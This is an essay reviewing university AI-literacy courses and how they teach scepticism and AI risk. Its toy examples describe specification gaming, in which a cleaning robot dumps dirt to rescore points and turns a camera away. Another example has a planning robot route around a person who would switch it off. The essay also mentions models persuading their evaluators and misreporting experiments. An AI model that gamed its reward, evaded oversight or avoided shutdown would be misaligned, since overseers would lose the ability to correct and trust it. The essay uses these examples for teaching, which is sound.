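Russell and Norvig treat the danger as a design fault that research might correct, which is easier to teach than a prediction. Students should know that Russell also campaigns publicly about this danger. Their book is more than 1,000 pages long and assumes programming and mathematics, so a general education teacher can borrow its examples but could hardly assign it. Norvig served on the committee for the AI area of CS2023, but alignment did not become a topic in that area.

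### Two reviews of existing courses

We can't tell from guidelines and textbooks how teachers use them. In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) compared how courses handle technical systems, harms to society and skills for work. They confirmed 16 courses as relevant and have so far analysed six in depth, three of them from a single AI degree programme.

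Technical coverage was generally strong in the six courses. All of them covered harms such as bias, surveillance and job losses, but some did not always trace a harm to the data or design choices behind it. Courses with the most social criticism often didn't fully explain the mechanism behind a harm, while the more technical ones paid less attention to communication and governance. Teachers seldom explicitly graded skills such as communication. The courses that best connected these elements used a case or a project.

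Zare and colleagues call this work in progress and warn that public course materials may not match what happens in class. They accepted only courses that dealt with effects on society, so we can't use the fact that all six did to estimate how many ordinary AI courses leave harm out. The finding about poorly explained mechanisms is more useful, because a student who learns that an algorithm was unfair, but not how it became so, can't judge whether a proposed fix would work.

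In *Beyond Prompting*, a paper for an AAAI conference, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) reviewed courses devoted to AI safety. They call their survey "illustrative rather than exhaustive", and its table has nine entries: five from American universities, one from the training organisation BlueDot Impact and three from Japan. University courses tended to begin with how AI works, move on to problems such as alignment and deliberate attacks, and then have students test systems or analyse failures. The Japanese offerings concentrated on ethics and gave students less practice in testing.

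The survey covers only nine offerings from a few countries, so it can't show what is taught worldwide. Its ratings are also rough. For example, Tan and colleagues say a Princeton seminar includes coding projects that replicate safety research, yet they rate its technical practice as "limited". Most of the university courses are for people already studying computing or engineering.

Tan and colleagues' own seven-week course in Japan is more relevant to non-specialists because it involved no programming. It was mainly for graduate students in science and engineering, but exchange undergraduates could join. Groups chose a way that AI can fail, planned how to test for it and proposed a remedy. Of the 35 students, 19 answered a survey at the end, and 16 of those felt they had learned, at least somewhat, to reason about ethics and safety. Two felt they had not learned it at all. Nobody tested the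 students before and after the course, and the most satisfied students may have been the most likely to reply. Some students asked for more technical content, so Tan and colleagues plan to add five-to-eight-minute demonstrations run by the teacher.

### What computing can add

In a computing class, students can give a machine a goal and watch it produce something they didn't want. Almost anyone who has written even a short program has had this experience, because a computer carries out instructions as written, including the mistakes. It shows students that it is common for a system to do what people said instead of what they meant, and that this doesn't require the system to be hostile.

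Computing courses also teach what a test can prove. Machine learning students hold back some examples during training, because success on familiar examples may not carry over to new ones. The AI that learned to go to the coin's usual place would have passed any test in which the coin stayed there. Students can also learn the computer security principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs. The same principle applies when someone gives an AI agent access to their email.

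Ten weeks of debugging in a first programming course can strengthen the belief that a faulty line of code causes every AI failure. Teachers can prevent this by having the class train a small model and look for the line that makes its decisions. Students will not find one, because the decisions depend on numerical values learned from data.

### A robot that scores points for cleaning

Russell and Norvig mention a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it picks up. It can raise its score by dumping the dirt back onto the floor and cleaning it up again. A class can work through a small version of this example on a laptop, or with three paper crumbs and a cup.

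There are three crumbs on the floor. On each move the robot can pick up one crumb, empty its bag onto the floor or wait. It gets one point for every crumb it picks up, and it has ten moves. The owner wants a clean floor, which takes three moves and earns 3 points, but the plan below earns 8.

| Moves | Action | Crumbs left on the floor | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Pick up three crumbs | 0 | 3 |
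| 4 | Empty the bag | 3 | 3 |
| 5–7 | Pick up three crumbs | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | Empty the bag | 3 | 6 |
| 9–10 | Pick up two crumbs | 1 | 8 |

Each of the ten moves has three choices, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans, few enough for a laptop to check them all. The highest possible score is 8, and every plan that reaches it empties the bag twice.

Next, the class compares two weaker programs. The first looks only one move ahead and waits if no move would earn a point. It picks up the three crumbs and stops, as the owner hoped. The second looks two moves ahead. Once the floor is clean, it calculates that waiting twice earns nothing, while emptying the bag and picking up a crumb earns a point, so it empties the bag. Both programs had the same bad scoring rule, but the fault only appeared when the planning improved, so an owner who had tested only the first program would have thought the rule was fine.

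Students then try to repair the rule. Taking off one point each time the robot empties its bag isn't enough, because the plan in the table still earns 6 points. The penalty has to be more than three points, because a full bag holds three crumbs, so emptying it can earn the robot at most three more points.

Someone will suggest rewarding the clean floor itself. Suppose a camera checks the floor at the end, and the robot gets 10 points if no crumbs are visible, minus one for every move other than waiting. Cleaning the floor now earns 7 points, and emptying the bag only loses points. But the new rule is safe only if the robot can't reach the camera, because turning it to the wall takes one move and earns 9 points.

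This part of the toy example carries over best to powerful systems. A system that can plan further ahead and take more kinds of action has more ways to satisfy a badly written goal, including some its designers never considered. The language models that learned from human feedback to convince their evaluators did something similar.

The toy example is heavily simplified. The robot's program calculates the score and picks the highest, whereas training shapes a chatbot's behaviour without necessarily giving it the aim of scoring well. The robot also has no model of its owner and no way to resist being unplugged, and anyone in the room can see the crumbs. The example shows one way a tendency to undermine control could arise, but turning the camera is at most a very simplified version of the ability to do so, and the example can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

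The three camps would draw different lessons from it. Yudkowsky and Soares would point to the second program and ask what happens when the planner is better than the people writing the rules. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor could reply that the class found each fault by watching the robot, which is how engineers improve most machines. Bender and Hanna might ask who chose the score. If a benefits office rewards its software for closing cases quickly, the software can score well by rejecting people who qualify, and the managers who set the target are responsible for those rejections.

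## Yale's course for future presidents and the teaching of scepticism

In spring 2024 Yale University offered an AI course for students who would never sign up for programming. In *Artificial Intelligence for Future Presidents*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues describe how they designed and taught it. They took the idea from "Physics for Future Presidents", a course at the University of California, Berkeley. That course tried to keep policy and politics out, but the Yale teachers included both, so students discussed regulation and elections as well as the technology.

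The promise of "no math, no programming" helped attract students. Seventy-five enrolled for credit and 67 finished. Most were undergraduates, of whom only about one in ten studied science or engineering. A dozen came from the law, medical and business schools.

Candon and colleagues explained the course by comparing it to a driver's licence. A driver doesn't need to know how to build a car, but should have a sense of what it can and cannot do, and know enough not to buy a bad one. The comparison suits a consumer better than a president, because driving lessons don't teach people how to decide whether a new kind of car should be allowed on the road. That decision is closer to the one voters have to make about AI.

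### A headline, then a lecture

Each lecture began with 15 minutes on a news story about AI from the previous few days. The discussion ended with an anonymous poll, and students often found that their classmates disagreed about things they had thought were obvious. Within weeks, students were bringing in their own stories.

Because the teachers chose prominent stories, students often had to judge claims about technology they hadn't studied yet. Candon and colleagues think this was good practice, but it also left students without facts they needed, so they plan to choose stories closer to the syllabus. That change would give students less practice at judging news about unfamiliar technology, which most people have to do.

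Of the 24 lectures, six covered foundations, four machine learning, eight issues such as bias and job loss, and six applications such as medicine. None was devoted to loss of control or existential risk. The closest were the lectures on policy, the future of AI, and artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the mental work people do). Candon and colleagues say they discussed "even the most critical and alarmist viewpoints", and give existential threats as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares could fairly object that calling these views "alarmist" judges them before considering the arguments, although the word comes from the paper and may not have been used in class.

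One of the six problem sets taught something useful about control without mentioning it. Students wired a simulated vehicle with two wheels and two sensors, and saw that small changes to the wiring produced surprisingly complex behaviour. Then they watched a mystery vehicle move and tried to work out its wiring, which was much harder. A student who has failed to work out how such a simple vehicle is wired by watching it has good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know what goes on inside a large AI model because it passed a test.

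### The ten things in late 2026

Early in the term, two lectures introduced "10 Things about AI". Several of the ten are about how to read the news: AI is hard to define, its successes rest on decades of work, and people judge it against science fiction instead of science. These points still hold because none depends on what AI can do in a particular year.

Another item is that AI "highlights the ceiling, not the floor". Announcements show a system at its best, but a hospital that relies on the system also has to deal with its worst performance. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) found in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that models with remarkable abilities still failed in seemingly simple situations, so this warning is as useful as it was in 2024.

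"It is easy to over-estimate AI's capabilities" is still true, but a lecture for beginners should also warn against under-estimating them. In early 2026 most experts still thought original mathematics was beyond AI, and they soon turned out to be wrong.

The weakest item is "AI is very hot now, but winter will come". An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse, as happened in the 1970s and late 1980s. No winter had come by December 2026, and AI had become far more capable. One may still come, since investors can lose patience with any technology. But the prediction has no date and no definition of winter, so nothing can prove it wrong. It could also mislead students about risk, because criminals could keep using existing models even if funding collapsed.

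A course can teach students the habit of checking any claim by asking questions such as who ran the test and how often the system failed. It can also teach verdicts, such as "AI can't do original mathematics", which may have been right when the lecturer wrote the slide but can become outdated. Students need some verdicts, because they can't judge anything without facts. But if a course teaches mostly verdicts, within a few years its graduates will be confident in claims that are out of date.

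### Doubting a promotional video

The first essay was the course's main exercise in scepticism. Students chose one of three videos, each a few years old, in which a major company announced a new AI product. All three products were more than a year past their promised release dates and still not in general use. Students had to give at least three reasons why a viewer should have been suspicious when the video came out. They needed little technical knowledge because many of the clues were in the staging. For instance, if a robot folds one shirt on an empty table, a viewer can ask what it would do with a full laundry basket, or how many attempts the company filmed.

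This is a good habit to teach, and the class had practised it three times before writing. But doubt was the right answer to every video, so a student who believed nothing any company said would have done well. Some real products do match their announcements, and a teacher could easily add a video of one that arrived on time and worked, without telling the class which it was. Students would then have to give reasons for both belief and doubt, and decide which were stronger.

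Students can ask the same questions about warnings. They should notice that the laboratory tests of simulated oversight included an instruction to reach a goal "at all costs", just as they would notice the empty table. They should also ask whether an impatient user might give an AI agent a similar instruction, because a staged test can still reveal a real weakness.

### Bergstrom and West's free course

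Carl Bergstrom, a biologist, and Jevin West, a data scientist, teach at the University of Washington. Their *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines* (2025) offers 18 free online lessons on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each lesson takes five to ten minutes and ends with a principle and a question for discussion. Bergstrom and West use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk meant to impress or persuade, by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

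In the abstract of his talk *Modern day oracles or bullshit machines*, Bergstrom describes a general education course for every college freshman and high school student. In their instructor guide, *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines*, Bergstrom and West place the course in the humanities and want students to learn when and why to use a chatbot and, perhaps most importantly, why not to. Teachers can spend an hour on each lesson or fit all of them into about two weeks.

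Many of the exercises build habits. In one, students ask a chatbot for quotations from famous people and then try to find the originals. In another, the class holds two five-minute text conversations, one with a chatbot and the other with a colleague of the teacher who is outside the room, and votes on which one was with the chatbot.

The lessons cover deepfakes, writing, education, science and democracy, but none is about loss of control. The guide does include a project in which students imagine the world fifty years from now. Bergstrom and West tell them to expect an "existential struggle" over AI, because the assignment is science fiction.

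The table compares some of the course's claims with what AI could do in December 2026.

| Lesson | Claim | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language models are not capable of logical reasoning | Out of date |
| 3 | Fluent language leads people to overestimate a machine | Holds |
| 5 | A model's abilities come from training, not from step-by-step instructions | Holds |
| 6 | A model's account of why it did something is unreliable | Holds as a warning |
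| 6 | Language models aren't conscious | Nobody has an agreed test |
| 12 | Automated systems are nowhere near rigorous, innovative science | Out of date, most clearly in mathematics |
| 12 | The point of science is to understand the world, not to produce papers | Holds, as a judgement about value |
| 16 | Past progress doesn't guarantee future progress | Holds |
| 16 | Language models will soon run into serious problems with their training data | Has not stopped progress |

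Bergstrom and West expected some of their claims to turn out wrong, and they publish corrections in the *Changelog* of Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines. Few textbooks show students so openly how experts change their minds. In February 2025, within days of announcing the course, they withdrew a flat statement that language models don't engage in logical reasoning. In September 2025 they accepted that models can pass a short Turing test, in which a non-expert judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. They have also added abilities that surprised them, such as working out where a photograph was taken.

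The corrections are incomplete, though. Bergstrom and West softened the text of the first lesson, *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, but kept a closing principle that warns students not to think that models are "capable of logical reasoning". Students are most likely to remember that principle. As of mid-September 2026, the *Changelog* has no entry for lessons 12 and 16, which have aged worst.

Lesson 16, *The First-Step Fallacy*, takes reasonable scepticism too far. Bergstrom and West rightly criticise the assumption that because AI has recently made surprising progress, even greater progress must follow. But they also predict "fundamental limits" and trouble ahead, partly because new models will increasingly be trained on text that older models wrote. They compare this to photocopying a photocopy until the page is unreadable. The effect does occur in experiments, but it hasn't stopped AI from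 solving the kind of mathematics that the lesson lists among the things AI "can't do". Bergstrom and West had good reason to say that progress might stop, but much less reason to predict that it soon would.

Lesson 12, *The AI Scientist*, has a similar problem. Bergstrom and West describe a 2024 system that was billed as automating research for about $15 a paper and that misreported its own experiments. Their criticism was fair, but they then generalise from this one system to say that language models "don't reason".

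People still argue over whether AI models "really" reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research from the Santa Fe Institute in which models beat reasoning tests by using superficial shortcuts, and a project in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems. The dispute matters for predicting where a model will fail, but much less for judging how much harm it could do, because an AI that finds a flaw in a bank's software is just as dangerous if it used a shortcut to find it.

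### Why teach doubt first?

Candon and colleagues wanted "healthy skepticism" because news reports often exaggerate what AI can do, sometimes deliberately. Bergstrom and West argue in *Turing Tests and Bullshit Benchmarks* that people also readily credit a talking machine with understanding because, for tens of thousands of years, anything that could talk could also think. Beginners are the easiest to fool, because the less people know about a subject, the more credible they find a chatbot's answers on it.

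Students also use chatbots every day and already know how impressive they can be. Bergstrom and West therefore see scepticism as the side of the debate that students are missing, and they expect students to reach their own conclusions. They announced the course on the internet forum Hacker News in a thread of the same title, *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines* (2025), where they described their view as "cautious, but not deflationary".

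One commenter in that thread, an OpenAI employee giving a personal opinion, called the course "fairly hazardous to students" and thought it might leave them worse off. The commenter advised people to consider how fast AI is improving as well as what it can do now, and to expect reliability to lag behind ability by perhaps two years. The commenter also thought people who predict doom are probably wrong, but those who belittle them usually understand less. Another reader replied that the lesson on the first-step fallacy already dealt with this argument. An OpenAI employee has an obvious interest in AI's reputation, but the commenter's advice on the pace of progress has held up better than the lesson.

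The objection is that students who are taught to doubt claims about what AI can do, but not claims about what it can't, will learn to dismiss the first kind altogether. They will probably dismiss warnings as well, because most warnings begin with a claim about what AI can do. *No, They Aren't Doing That*, the sixth lesson of Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines, tells students that language models "aren't afraid of you turning them off". That may well be true, but a student could wrongly conclude that an AI system would never interfere with an attempt to turn it off.

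Bergstrom responded to a related point in the thread by saying it would be "great" if students decided he and West were too sceptical, and also great if they decided the course wasn't sceptical enough. This is generous, but that judgement is hard for an eighteen-year-old with no technical background who has just read 18 principles by two professors.

The three camps would see the problem differently. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna would probably reply that a course that leans towards doubt only offsets the fortunes companies spend on promoting AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor could point to the Yale videos, in which impressive demonstrations did not become everyday products on schedule. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that worrying too little about superintelligence is a much worse error than worrying too much, because people could not recover from it.

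A teacher can meet the objection and keep teaching scepticism by applying it to denials of AI's abilities too. If someone says that AI can't do a particular job, students can ask when that person last tried using AI for it, and with which model. A teacher could give the class the first lesson's original claim about logical reasoning and ask what evidence would have shown, in February 2025, that it was too strong.

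### Scoring predictions

The Yale course already had the beginnings of a better remedy. In the first problem set, students read about common mistakes in forecasting AI, including an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. They then predicted when certain events would happen, such as an AI system creating a pop song that reaches the Billboard top ten, or a major American city replacing all its human-driven taxis with autonomous cars. In the last problem set, they saw their predictions again and could change them, but had to cite something that had changed their minds. Most became more optimistic on some topics and more pessimistic on others.

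As Candon and colleagues describe it, the exercise ends with the revision, so students learn that their views have changed but not whether they were right. Most of the events were probably years away. To score the students' predictions, the teacher would have to ask how likely an event is to happen by the last day of term and decide in advance what counts, such as whether an AI system has created a song if a person writes the tune and the AI sings it.

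The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, is simple enough for a course without mathematics. Students write down a probability for each event. When the outcome is known, it counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They subtract the outcome from the probability, square the result, and take the average over all the events. In symbols, for *N* events with probabilities *p* and outcomes *o*:

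Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose there are four events, and the first two happen.

| Student | Probabilities | Squared gaps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.9025, 0.9025, 0.0025, 0.0025 | 0.4525 |
| Ben | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.9025, 0.9025 | 0.4525 |
| Chloe | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
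| Dev | 80%, 60%, 40%, 10% | 0.04, 0.16, 0.16, 0.01 | 0.0925 |

Ana, who doubts everything, does as badly as Ben, who believes everything. An essay graded only for doubt would have favoured Ana. Chloe beats both by admitting that she doesn't know. She is well calibrated, since half of the events happened, but her forecasts are useless to anyone who has to choose between the events. Dev does best because he gave higher probabilities to the events that happened.

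The score also rewards honesty. If Dev believes an event has a 70% chance, he can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). If he says 100% to sound confident, he can expect a worse score, 0.30.

Four events are far too few to show who is good at forecasting. Twenty would be better for one term, but they shouldn't all be about new abilities, because then Ben would look like the better forecaster if AI happened to advance quickly that term, and Ana would if it advanced slowly. The list could also include questions about laws, accidents and missed release dates.

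The Brier score can't settle the argument about extinction. Suppose three people forecast the chance of human extinction by 2040, and one says 95%, one 5% and one 0.01%. If humanity survives, they score 0.9025, 0.0025 and almost exactly 0. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Scoring this question alone would therefore always favour the lowest forecast, even if the real danger was 50% and people were lucky.

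Students can still score forecasts of smaller events related to the danger, such as whether a government will delay the release of another AI model before the end of term. People who are often right about such events deserve some attention when they forecast larger ones, although skill at forecasting the next three months may not extend to unprecedented events.

### What the student evaluations measured

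Of the 67 students who finished the Yale course, 54 filled in the university's anonymous evaluation. They rated the course 4.0 out of 5 overall, compared with an average of 3.6 for computer science courses. They rated it 4.1 for organisation, against 3.8, and 3.6 for clear feedback that improved their learning, against 3.5. Candon and colleagues acknowledge that the grading of essays needed clearer instructions. They also caution that computer science courses are not an ideal comparison.

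The students' written comments are encouraging. One student reported learning "to be skeptical of AI systems", and another wrote that it is easy both to underestimate and to overestimate the future of AI. The second comment suggests that at least some students learned more than scepticism. But these are self-reports, and people often misjudge how much they have learned.

The evaluation didn't answer the main question of whether students became better at telling good claims about AI from bad ones. A student who used to believe nine claims out of ten and now believes one in ten is more sceptical, but may be no more accurate. The predictions moved in both directions, which is evidence that the course didn't simply make everyone doubtful, but nobody checked whether they had moved closer to the truth. The evaluation also missed the eight students who left before the end, and it couldn't show what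 anyone would remember a year later.

A teacher could use about an hour of class time to test whether students had learned to judge claims about AI or only to dismiss them. On the first day, students would read ten short claims, five accurate and five not, and give each a probability of being true. The list would include claims that AI has or will have some ability, claims that it doesn't or won't, and warnings. On the last day, the class would do the same with ten new claims. If students had learned to judge claims, they would give the accurate ones higher probabilities than the false ones, by a wider margin than on the first day. If they had only become more dismissive, their probabilities for both would have fallen by about the same amount.

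## The University of Texas course and the time given to AI risk

In the summer of 2023, six weeks before term, the dean of natural sciences at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) asked for an AI course for people with no technical background. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting one-credit online seminar of the same name. It attracted 788 people, including 132 undergraduates taking it for credit. Most of the others were staff, faculty and graduate students who sat in. The seminar gave one of its 14 weeks to "AI Alignment and Existential Threats", whereas Yale's course for future presidents had no lecture on existential risk.

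A different expert lectured each week, so the topics didn't connect well, and half the people surveyed found the readings difficult. In fall 2024 the team turned the seminar into a three-credit course for undergraduates, which Xu, Procko and colleagues (2026) describe in a second paper, *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society*. Students finished the week's readings, short videos and a written reflection by Tuesday night. On Thursday they joined a live session with Peter Stone, a UT Austin computer scientist and chief scientist of Sony AI. According to UT Austin's *Live Class Sessions*, about 20 students sat in a studio with him, and each spoke for an online chat room of about ten.

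The course also met a university ethics requirement. In the first five weeks, students watched extracts from an ethics course and learned about ten major ethical theories. UT Austin has since dropped that requirement, starting with students who graduated in May 2025, according to its *Flags Requirement Changes FAQs*.

### The readings and lecture for week 13

UT Austin's *Pre-Class Modules* lists four readings for the week on alignment and existential threats. One is a news article by Jackie Davalos and Leon Yin about software that wrongly accuses students of using AI to cheat. Students also read extracts from Anwar and colleagues' long survey of unsolved problems in making language models safe. The extracts explain why training doesn't reliably produce a model that behaves as intended, and how attackers can trick or sabotage one. Another reading is four pages on badly designed scoring rules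 for self-driving cars, from a paper Stone co-wrote. The last is part of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay from 2000 by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-copying machines could endanger humanity, and proposed that scientists give up some kinds of research.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the week 13 lecture in the 2023 seminar, and Xu and colleagues cut the seminar's recordings into shorter videos for the new course. Aaronson had already spoken on the subject to a student club in 2022. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* describes what he covered there: why many people foresee dangers as AI grows, the branches of the AI safety movement, the main ideas for aligning a powerful system, and his own work at OpenAI. That work included a way to mark text as written by AI, which may be why an article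 about cheating detectors is on the list.

The false accusations are the kind of present harm that Emily Bender and Alex Hanna prioritize. The paper on scoring rules explains how a system can end up with the wrong goal, and Joy's essay describes how technology might end humanity. But none of the four readings focuses on the steps in between, where a system with the wrong goal becomes able to resist correction. Those are the steps that critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt, so students need to see them explained. None of the readings makes the opposing case. A teacher could now add Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay on AI as a normal technology, which came out in 2025, too late for this class.

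Xu and colleagues list four objectives for the course, and none mentions alignment or control. The closest is that students should be able to evaluate the benefits and risks of AI. Another is that they should be able to tell AI apart from its portrayal in science fiction. This is useful, but machines that escape control are a common film plot, so students may decide the whole subject is fiction unless a teacher explains which parts researchers have studied.

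### What fits into one week

In the syllabus, Stone's *AI Literacy*, week 13 counts for little of the grade. Reading, comprehension questions, reflections and class participation make up 55% of the grade, so each week is worth about 4%. Students may drop their lowest mark in each of reading, reflections and participation, and three of their marks for comprehension questions. A student who had kept up all term could therefore skip week 13, the last before the autumn break, without lowering their grade. They could do the same with the week on bias, misinformation or work, but most of the technical topics come up again in an assignment.

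In about 90 minutes, a class can follow one way that people might lose control of an AI system and compare a few views of how likely that is. There isn't time to explain from the beginning what an agent is, or why a system that passed its tests may fail elsewhere, but the Texas students have already spent weeks on both. Stone and the other teachers present AI throughout the course as the study of agents that sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act. The five assignments, none of which requires programming knowledge, could also prepare students for week 13.

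| Assignment | What students do | How a teacher could use it in week 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Break a daily routine into steps and make a simulated robot move | Compare written instructions with learned behaviour |
| Planning and search | Guide an agent across a grid, then watch a program find the shortest route | Show that a planner will use any route the rules allow |
| Probabilistic reasoning | Watch a robot estimate its position from unreliable sensors | Discuss when an uncertain system should stop and ask |
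| Machine learning | Train a model to recognise nearby objects, then test it on pictures from the internet | Explain why good results may not carry over to new conditions |
| Generative AI | Change a chatbot's settings, compare models and look for invented facts | Ask what happens when a system acts on an invented fact |

The machine learning assignment includes another lesson that applies to rare disasters. If 95 of 100 pictures show cups and five show spoons, a model that always answers "cup" is 95% accurate but never recognises a spoon. Similarly, an agent can have an excellent average score even if it fails in every dangerous case, because those cases make up so little of the test.

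The teacher has to make these connections, since the assignments don't test the risk material. The last of the five assignments is due in week 11. For the final project, students write a report of three to five pages on an AI tool related to their interests and examine one of its risks in detail. A student could choose loss of control, but someone who starts from a tool for writing advertisements or reading X-rays is more likely to choose bias or privacy.

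A small addition to the planning assignment would fill the gap. A robot starts in the top left corner of a grid five squares long and two deep, and its goal is in the top right. The shortest route is four moves along the top row. Students then add a rule that a person standing by the middle square of that row switches the robot off whenever it gets there. When they run the search again, the program takes six moves, going down to the bottom row to get around the person.

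The search rejects any plan that crosses the middle square because that plan fails to reach the goal. The robot therefore avoids the off switch, though nobody told it to and it has no wish to survive. Students can then discuss what the toy version leaves out. A real system would have to know about the switch and be able to get around it, and its developers would have many chances to notice. An assignment question about this would probably teach students more than a second week of lectures, because they would have to work out the answer themselves.

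Yudkowsky and Soares would think that one week out of 14 is far too little time to spend on something that could kill everyone. The Texas teachers gave existential threats the same amount of time as bias, misinformation or AI's effects on work. That choice is easy to defend in a class that disagrees about which of these topics matters most.

### What the student surveys can show

Xu and colleagues say that 206 students answered their survey at the end of the three-credit course, but that seems to be the number who finished the course, because their table of ratings gives 181 respondents and its rows add up to 179. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the live Thursday session most important (4.37), followed by the videos on AI (4.15), the videos on ethics (4.12), the assignments (3.98), the ethics project (3.94) and the comprehension questions (3.68).

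The ratings help a teacher decide what to keep, but they don't measure what students learned. Students also rated the parts of the course rather than its topics, so we don't know what they thought of week 13.

At the end of the 2023 seminar, Biswas and colleagues tried to measure learning by asking participants how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with ten statements such as "I can evaluate news stories about AI". Participants rated each statement twice, once for their ability before the course and once for their ability now. Among about 150 people, the average rose on every statement, by between 0.97 and 1.37 points, including 1.19 for evaluating news stories and 1.03 for telling AI science from science fiction. None of the statements was about alignment or severe harm.

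Stone (2025), in *An AI Literacy Course for Anyone*, concludes that the course "achieved its main goal of improving AI literacy". That may be true, but these ratings can't establish it.

It makes sense to collect both answers at the end because beginners often don't know how much they don't know. Suppose that on the first day Maya would have rated her ability to judge news stories a 4. By December she realises that she was a 2 then and is only now a 4. If she had answered on the first day and again on the last, she would have given herself a 4 both times and seemed to have learned nothing. Giving both ratings in December corrects the mistake by recording her improvement from 2 to 4.

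But Leo can give the same two answers without having learned anything. After 14 weeks he expects to have improved, so he remembers knowing less at the start than he did. He has heard "neural network" so often that the phrase feels familiar, though he couldn't explain it. The survey's instructions also told him to compare his ability before the course with his ability now, which encourages people to find a difference. The people who answered may have been unusually keen, since live attendance fell from 387 in the first week to 170 later on. Biswas and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain them, but this doesn't show how many respondents were like Maya and how many were like Leo.

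A knowledge test would separate the two, because Leo's new confidence wouldn't help him answer the questions. For example, students could read that a model identified 98% of tumours in one hospital's scans, then say what this proves about how well it would work at a hospital with different scanners.

Even a test before and after the course can mislead, because people also learn about AI outside class, and in the fall of 2023 it was constantly in the news. Testing similar students who don't take the course corrects for this. Suppose the class goes from 9 correct answers out of 20 to 14, while students on the waiting list go from 9 to 12. The class gained five points, but three probably came from outside the course, so the course added about two. The comparison is most reliable if the university assigns places by lottery, since students who sign up early may be more interested in AI than those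 who sign up late.

Teachers don't have to write the whole test themselves. *The AI Literacy Heptagon* (2025), a framework for universities, cites a test that Marie Hornberger and colleagues developed with students in Germany and validated, meaning they checked whether its questions measure what they are supposed to. The test dates from 2023, before AI agents were in common use, so a teacher interested in advanced AI risk would have to add questions and try them out first.

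Another option is to grade what students produce. *From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026) describes a course at George Mason University in which students with no background in computing build image classifiers and test whether chatbots can reason, marking each answer separately from the explanation. Shehu compared student work from four stages of the course and found that it moved from intuition to technically informed designs with safeguards. This is better evidence than a self-rating because other people could check the work. But Shehu taught the course and judged the results herself, without a comparison group. Her students discuss misuse, security and the design of agents, but the list of topics doesn't include alignment or existential risk.

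### What universities now require

More students will soon be required to study AI. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Launches AI Critical Literacy Program for All First-Year Undergraduate Students* describes a two-hour online course that Cornell University launched in spring 2026. It covers how AI works, its ethics, its effect on education, and how to write a personal policy for using it. The newspaper relays a report of "measurable gains in literacy" during the pilot but doesn't say how they were measured. Two hours is enough to help students decide whether to let a chatbot draft an essay, but it leaves little time for other topics.

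Purdue University has introduced an "AI working competency" that undergraduates need to graduate, starting in 2026–27. Each discipline has its own version, which industry advisory boards help keep current (The College Fix, *Purdue introduces AI working competency graduation requirement*). Ohio State University teaches the basics of generative AI in a seminar that all undergraduates take (ScholarshipsCanada, *Ohio State Launches Bold AI Fluency Initiative to Redefine Learning and Innovation*). At the State University of New York, students who entered in fall 2026 study AI as part of general education, with an emphasis on evaluating information and the ethics of sharing it (WSHU, *SUNY to mandate civic discourse and AI education for students*, 2025). These programmes mostly teach students to use AI well. Purdue's approach will probably be the most helpful at work, but a nursing student who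 learns only about AI in nursing may never discuss who should be able to delay the release of a dangerous model.

UT Austin is also about to require AI. It announced a new core curriculum in August (UT Austin, 2026), and the task force that designed it proposed a "Computer Science & AI" requirement for all undergraduates. The first courses are due in fall 2027. The task force expects students to analyse privacy, bias, transparency and the impact of AI on work and civic life. It also wants a strong technical component, and rules out courses that "merely prompt AI systems". Its report doesn't mention alignment or loss of control, so a teacher could drop week 13 from the existing course and still meet the criteria. The livestream might be a bigger obstacle, because the task force wants core courses to meet in person unless the provost's office approves an exception.

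One week on the subject is therefore fairly generous. Emory University's introduction to AI applications, Freire's *DATASCI 185*, is similar. It has a single lecture on long-term safety and alignment, right after one on misinformation and deepfakes.

Instructors' priorities might explain why AI risk gets so little time, but the best recent survey didn't cover it. In April 2026, 500 instructors at four-year American institutions rated the importance of 26 AI skills for Ithaka S+R's *AI Skills for College Graduates*. They rated responsible use of AI highest, and also gave high ratings to keeping a person accountable for decisions, disclosing the use of AI, checking its output and recognising the limits of one's own expertise. Two-thirds said they taught students to disclose their use of AI, probably as part of what they already taught about academic honesty.

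None of the 26 skills concerns severe harm to society. The list comes from HiBob, which makes software for personnel departments, and describes what an employer might want from an office worker. The four skills in its "AI safety, ethics, and governance" category are protecting sensitive data, following the rules, keeping people accountable and disclosing AI use. Instructors had no chance to rate societal risk, so we can't conclude that they think it unimportant.

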